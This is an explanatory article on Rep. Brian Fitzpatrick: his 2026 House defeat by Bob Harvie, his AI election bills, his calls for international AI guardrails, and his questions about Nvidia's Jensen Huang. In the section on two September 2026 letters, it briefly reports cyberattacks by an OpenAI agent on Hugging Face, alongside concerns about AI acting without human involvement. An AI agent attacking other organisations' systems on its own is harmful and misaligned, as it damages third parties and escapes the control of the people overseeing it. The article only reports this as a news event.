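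The complaint about tariffs was weak if it was about Fitzpatrick's own votes, since he had voted against the tariffs, as Catalini pointed out in September. The "meaningless gesture" line was harder to answer, because both of the 2025 bills he opposed became law and the health insurance subsidies expired despite the petition he signed. Harvie could also argue that any Republican, however independent, helped keep the party's leaders in control of the House. The House Democrats' campaign arm, the DCCC, based its television ads on that argument.

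Fitzpatrick campaigned as an independent-minded Republican and kept his distance from Trump. He offered an affordability agenda, so by February 2026 both he and Harvie were centering their campaigns on living costs (Spotlight PA, 2026). At the end of 2025 Fitzpatrick had about $7.4 million in the bank to Harvie's $408,000, and by mid-October 2026 he had spent $11.7 million, more than four times as much as Harvie.

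Much of Fitzpatrick's campaign was about Harvie. His first attack ads, running by late May, called Harvie a "king," "arrogant" and "elitist," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A 'king,' 'arrogant,' and 'elitist'* (2026). By September the two sides had exchanged corruption allegations and cease-and-desist letters, and the dispute had led to a defamation lawsuit, WHYY's *Pa. election 2026* (2026) reported. Rizzo's *Bob Harvie Goes to Washington* (2026) reported that Fitzpatrick's side had falsely alleged an FBI investigation into Harvie and spread its attacks on highway billboards and yard signs. Her article, in the Bucks County Beacon, is openly hostile to Fitzpatrick and relies on Democrats for its quotes. In the last days of the campaign, Fitzpatrick sued to remove a county election official he accused of bias against him, but a judge refused.

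Polls by Global Strategy Group, a Democratic firm, showed Fitzpatrick ahead by six points in March and four in early August, then tied with Harvie in early October. A late October poll by Siena University for The New York Times and The Inquirer had Harvie ahead 48 to 46, well within its margin of error. Fitzpatrick had 46 percent in all three public polls that month and finished with 47, so most of the undecided voters probably went to Harvie.

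Rizzo called the result a "surprise upset," but by then most forecasters rated the race a tossup, and one rated it as leaning Democratic on the eve of the election. The result would have been more surprising in May, when 6abc's *Bob Harvie set to take on incumbent Brian Fitzpatrick* (2026) still described the Democrats as facing an uphill battle.

### Why he lost

The Associated Press called the race at 12:37 a.m. on November 4. Harvie won by 189,926 votes to 169,255. No Democrat had won the area's congressional race since 2008.

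Democrats credited Harvie's focus on prices. Steve Santarsiero, whom Fitzpatrick beat in 2016 and who now chairs the county Democratic committee, said economic concerns were "probably the most important issue," according to WHYY's *Blue wave in Bucks* (2026). They may well have been, but this doesn't distinguish the race from others, because Democrats talked about prices and won all over the country. NBC News projected a House of 259 Democrats and 176 Republicans. Roth (2026), in *Bucks County Democrats tried for years to unseat Brian Fitzpatrick*, also described Harvie's win as part of a national wave.

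Republican candidates for the House took 51.1 percent of the Pennsylvania vote in 2024 and 43.0 percent in 2026, a drop of 8.0 points. Fitzpatrick's share fell by 9.3 points, leaving him almost three points short of winning. If his share had fallen only as much as his party's did statewide, he would have finished with about 48.4 percent and still lost. This suggests that factors particular to Bucks County account for only a point or so of his decline, though the comparison is rough because the state total includes safe seats and districts where one party had no candidate.

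Other Republican incumbents had the same problem. Democrats gained four seats in Pennsylvania, as many as they had targeted, and won 11 of the state's 17. A year earlier, Christopher Nicholas, a Republican consultant, had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that Fitzpatrick was the least vulnerable of the four Republicans whom Democrats were targeting. He noted that Fitzpatrick had survived 2018 and that national Democrats seldom spent as much against him as they promised. This time the DCCC spent $2 million on television ads for Harvie, according to Rizzo, which narrowed the spending gap but did not close it.

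Shapiro openly helped Harvie, but the effect is hard to measure. The governor endorsed Harvie before the primary, hosted his primary night party and carried the district by 26 points in November. But Shapiro had carried it by 20 points in 2022, when Fitzpatrick won by nearly 10. A six-point gain for Shapiro cannot account for a swing of more than 15 points in the House race. His active support for a well-known local candidate may have mattered more, by persuading some of his voters to stop splitting their tickets.

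The returns give some support to that idea. If nearly everyone voted in both races, at least 14 percent of the district's voters chose both Shapiro and Fitzpatrick in 2022, because their shares add up to 114 percent, and at least 9 percent did in 2026. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found a woman who planned to vote for both men. But Shapiro's 2022 opponent, Doug Mastriano, was an unusually weak candidate, so many Republicans may have voted for Shapiro that year and returned to their party's candidate in 2026.

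Fitzpatrick's record still won him votes that other Republicans could not get. He ran 11 points ahead of the party's candidate for governor in the district and 4 points ahead of the statewide Republican share in House races. It is unknown whether his votes against Trump cost him support on the right. He received 32,000 fewer votes than in 2022, when overall turnout was only slightly higher, but the totals do not show how much of the drop came from Republicans staying home and how much from voters switching to Harvie. Democrats said the attack ads had repelled voters. He lost despite the ads, but it is also unknown how he would have done without them.

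The closest precedent is 2018, the other midterm with Trump in the White House. Fitzpatrick ran 11 points ahead of the Republican candidate for governor in both years, and he won in 2018 because that candidate got 40 percent of the district's vote, compared with 36 percent in 2026. His own vote total was nearly the same, at 169,053 in 2018 and 169,255 in 2026, but Harvie got 29,000 more votes than Wallace had in 2018.

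## Bills and statements on artificial intelligence

Fitzpatrick's first proposals on AI were two modest bills he backed in 2024, one to advise election officials about the technology and one to punish people who use it to impersonate candidates. By the fall of 2026 he was calling for international limits on AI itself.

### Advice for election offices

In May 2024 Fitzpatrick announced the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act with another Republican, Doug Lamborn of Colorado, and two Democrats, Chrissy Houlahan of Pennsylvania and Abigail Spanberger of Virginia. According to Brian Fitzpatrick's office, the bill would require the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small federal agency that supports state and local election offices, to issue a report with guidelines on AI. The EAC would have to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical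 standards for government and industry. The guidelines would cover:

- the uses and risks of AI in running elections
- cybersecurity risks to election offices
- how AI-generated information can get in the way of accurate election information, and how offices should respond

An election office might learn from the guidelines, for instance, what to do when a chatbot gives voters the wrong registration deadline. The guidelines would be voluntary, and the EAC has almost no power to give orders to the states. It could already publish such advice without a new law, so the bill's main effect would have been to make sure that it did.

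Fitzpatrick, who once led the FBI's election crimes program, said the bill would help protect public trust in elections.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, had introduced a companion bill in March. The Senate Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired, approved it in May. Neither chamber passed its version, and both bills lapsed in January 2025.

### The AI Ads Act

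The second bill, the AI Ads Act (H.R. 9639), included penalties. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on September 17, 2024. *Bipartisan group of lawmakers convinced AI legislation to break through Congressional deadlock* (Merica, 2024), an Associated Press report, named Fitzpatrick as a co-sponsor, along with the Democrat Derek Kilmer of Washington and the Republican Lori Chavez-DeRemer of Oregon. *Chavez-DeRemer, Colleagues Introduce Landmark Bipartisan Bill to Combat Fraudulent AI Campaign Ads* (2024), from Chavez-DeRemer's office, listed the same four lawmakers.

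The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Ads Act* (2024) lists Schiff and 18 others, all Democrats, including Houlahan, but not Fitzpatrick. Members can add their names to a bill later, so he may have become a formal cosponsor after the text was printed. He publicly promoted the bill as his own.

The bill would amend a ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" that dates from the 1970s. Under that ban, candidates and the people who work for them may not pretend to speak for a rival on a matter that damages the rival. The AI Ads Act would make three changes:

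1. It would state that the ban includes misrepresentation through AI-generated content.
2. It would delete the words that limit the ban to candidates and their employees and agents. The ban would then apply to anyone, including parties and super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.
3. It would drop the requirement that the matter be damaging, and would also forbid people to pose as a political committee or organization, real or invented.

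Suppose thousands of voters get a phone call two days before an election in which a clone of a candidate's voice says she is dropping out. If her opponent's campaign made the call, existing law probably bans it, because campaign staff pretended to speak for her and damaged her. The ban does not apply if a super PAC or a lone supporter made the call without the campaign's involvement. The AI Ads Act would cover both calls, and the FEC could seek a fine from whoever was responsible.

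A similar case had already occurred in January 2024, when a political consultant sent New Hampshire Democrats a robocall in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The consultant had worked for one of Biden's rivals but said he had acted on his own, a situation in which the campaign law is weakest. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls, fined him $6 million under its own rules, but those rules would not cover a fake video on social media.

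"Right now, the FEC does not have the teeth," Fitzpatrick told Merica. That was true of outside groups, but mostly not of campaigns. Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, had asked the FEC in 2023 to confirm that the ban applied to deepfakes, and 52 members of Congress had supported the request. On September 19, two days after Schiff introduced the bill, the FEC closed the matter without issuing new rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*. The FEC also issued an interpretation that day stating that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. This made the bill's first change mostly redundant. The second still mattered, because only Congress can extend the ban to people the statute leaves out. Craig Holman, a Public Citizen lobbyist who helped write the bill, had also pointed out this gap to Merica.

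### Objections to the bill

In his statement on the Public Citizen petition, Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, quoted the law firm Holtzman Vogel's objection that the ban "is not a general false statements prohibition." The ban forbids people to claim a rival's authority. An attack ad that shows a candidate saying invented words might not claim her authority if it states that her opponent paid for it. The AI Ads Act would not change this part of the law, so it would not clearly ban the kind of deepfake that many people worry about most.

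The AI Ads Act's narrowness is also the best answer to objections about free speech and satire. The act would still require fraud, which excludes obvious jokes. A California law against election deepfakes covered a wide range of deceptive content, and a federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024 after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. Cases between an obvious joke and fraud, such as the "California Brian" parody site with its invented letter, would be harder to judge.

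Schiff promoted the bill as a modest measure, calling it "the lowest hanging fruit" in the misuse of AI in politics. The bill regulates impersonation and places no limits on how companies develop AI. Opponents of AI legislation in general warned that it could hold back American companies, which was a weak objection to this bill.

The sponsors had a weaker answer to doubts about the FEC. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most decisions take four votes, so the two sides can block each other. They deadlocked in June 2023 on Public Citizen's first petition about deepfakes. By May 2025, departures had left the FEC with only three members, too few to open an investigation or impose a fine. The AI Ads Act would give the FEC wider authority without fixing either problem. Even a working FEC must give the accused 15 days to respond to a complaint, and the voters in the example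 above would have gone to the polls by then.

### What became of the bills

Fitzpatrick and Schiff admitted that the AI Ads Act was unlikely to pass in 2024 but hoped to attach it to a bill that Congress had to pass before the end of the year. The act got no further than its referral to the House Administration Committee on the day Schiff introduced it, according to Congress Docket's *AI Ads Act* (2024).

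Only Fitzpatrick, of the bill's four main backers, returned to the House in January 2025. Schiff had moved to the Senate, where he reintroduced the bill in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026) makes the same changes to the law and names Schiff as its only sponsor. It will lapse on January 3, 2027, if Congress does not pass it. Fitzpatrick may have reintroduced one or both of his 2024 proposals in the House, but neither has become law.

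### Two letters in September 2026

By 2026 Fitzpatrick's concerns had moved from people using AI to deceive voters to AI systems causing harm by acting on their own. On September 16, ten House members, including Fitzpatrick and two other Republicans, signed a letter urging House leaders to act on AI immediately. According to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, the letter followed cyberattacks by an OpenAI agent on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and warnings from people at leading AI companies. The signers called the recent incidents "warning shots" and asked for laws to strengthen AI oversight, security and transparency.

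The letter cited dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved and others that were ready for committees to consider. Two signers, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, had introduced one of the most ambitious AI bills, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require the companies that build the most powerful systems to disclose risks, submit to independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government. By signing the letter, Fitzpatrick supported legislating soon but did not commit himself to the FRONTIER Act.

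The prospects were poor. A day earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that members could not agree on what to do and that Trump still opposed regulation.

Eight days after the first letter, Fitzpatrick and Suozzi sent another with their caucus's working group on AI, this one to Trump, who was meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. According to the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), they asked the administration to lead international work on standards for advanced AI and to coordinate with China on testing systems and reporting incidents. They also asked for clear consequences for anyone who uses AI in cyberattacks on American critical infrastructure. Fitzpatrick was running for re-election at the time, and he made the case for an international approach on national television two months later.

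### The "Face the Nation" interview

On November 29, less than four weeks after his defeat, Fitzpatrick said on CBS that without guardrails on artificial intelligence, the result would be "a very, very dangerous place, not just in America but in the world." He urged Congress to step in and work toward a global solution, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* (2026).

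The fullest summary of his reasoning, News Radio 1400 WRAK's *Fitzpatrick Calls For Global AI Guardrails* (2026), is an AI-assisted write-up, so its paraphrases deserve some caution. It reports that he worried about AI systems that operate without direct human involvement and cited an alleged cyberattack by automated bots. This was probably the attack on Hugging Face. He compared AI to climate change, as a problem no country can solve by restricting only itself. He argued that China would have to take part in the talks, and that the rules would have to be international so that companies that accepted limits were not at a disadvantage to those that refused them.

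Fitzpatrick also argued that AI companies were themselves asking for rules. "You've never had that in the history of our country," he said. This is an exaggeration, since Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, and its competitors complained that the law would protect its lead. Critics suspect a similar motive in AI. Hallas (2026) reported in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* that they see the safety campaign as a way to sideline American companies that favor more open models. A company can want protection from competitors and still be right about the danger, but its request for rules is weaker evidence of danger than Fitzpatrick suggested.

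Fitzpatrick differs from Trump most clearly on domestic AI rules. CBS's summary of the interview, reposted by VoteWiser, contrasted his call for a global effort with Trump's resistance to guardrails. Trump opposes broad restrictions that could slow American development, but WRAK reported that he had recently indicated support for joint safeguards with China, without giving details. The two may therefore be closer on working with China than the interview suggested.

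Fitzpatrick's 2024 bills were small but specific, and one proposed little more than changing a few phrases in a statute. His 2026 position is much broader and leaves the hardest details open, including what an agreement would limit and how countries would verify each other's compliance. Congress also depends on the president to negotiate with other countries. The House can pass domestic rules and fund inspectors, but it does not vote on treaties.

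### Questions about Nvidia

Most of the attention Fitzpatrick got that week was for his comments on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

In the CBS interview, the host asked Fitzpatrick about the White House's argument that Huang and Nvidia were critical to the economy. He replied that the public still needed "transparency and disclosure," according to CBS News. His questions, quoted at length by Camp (2026), in *It's Not Over*, a Townhall article, came down to three:

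- **Did Huang hold a security clearance, now or in the past?** People with clearances undergo background investigations and must report certain foreign contacts.
- **Why did he get no defensive briefing?** In such a briefing, officials warn a person about threats from foreign intelligence services. If the FBI and CIA knew about Alice Huang and said nothing, Fitzpatrick asked, did they regard Jensen Huang as a potential target of an espionage case?
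- **What was Alice Huang's status?** She might have been an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, he said, or Chinese intelligence might have recruited her in Singapore or the United States.

The third question left out the possibility that she was not a spy. NPR's *Republican wants FBI and CIA answers before questioning Nvidia chief* (2026) reported on November 25 that U.S. intelligence officials had told congressional staff they had no evidence that she was a spy or an intelligence asset. NPR's anonymous source added that officials believed she had passed along information after the relationship began. Fitzpatrick had spoken to NPR before it obtained this account, but four days later on CBS he was still discussing what kind of spy she might be.

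Fitzpatrick's questions about the briefing apply even if she never worked for China, because officials could still have failed to warn Huang about a risk. In the NPR interview, he asked what briefings the FBI and CIA gave and when, and he wanted to hear from both agencies before Huang spoke to House members. He also wanted answers from Attorney General Todd Blanche and from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department faced questions about Nvidia's chip exports to China.

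Fitzpatrick called the affair a "counterintelligence embarrassment" and described China as the main U.S. adversary in AI and semiconductors. He still wants China in the talks on AI safety. The two positions are compatible, as the September letter to Trump combined cooperation on testing with penalties for cyberattacks. But they would make an agreement hard to verify, because each side would have to let the other learn something about systems it is trying to protect from spies.

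Fitzpatrick did not get to ask Huang his questions in the House interview planned for December 1. On November 30, the Intelligence Committee's Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, announced that neither he nor the committee's senior Democrat would take part. The leaders of the Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China would question Huang instead. Wilkens (2026) reported in *House Republican Demands Answers From Trump Administration Over ‘Counterintelligence Embarrassment’* that Fitzpatrick told CNN that day that the administration was "certainly not being transparent." Huang's two appearances on Capitol Hill that week left members of both parties dissatisfied, according to the CBS transcript reposted by Christopher, and Congress planned a classified session for December 10.
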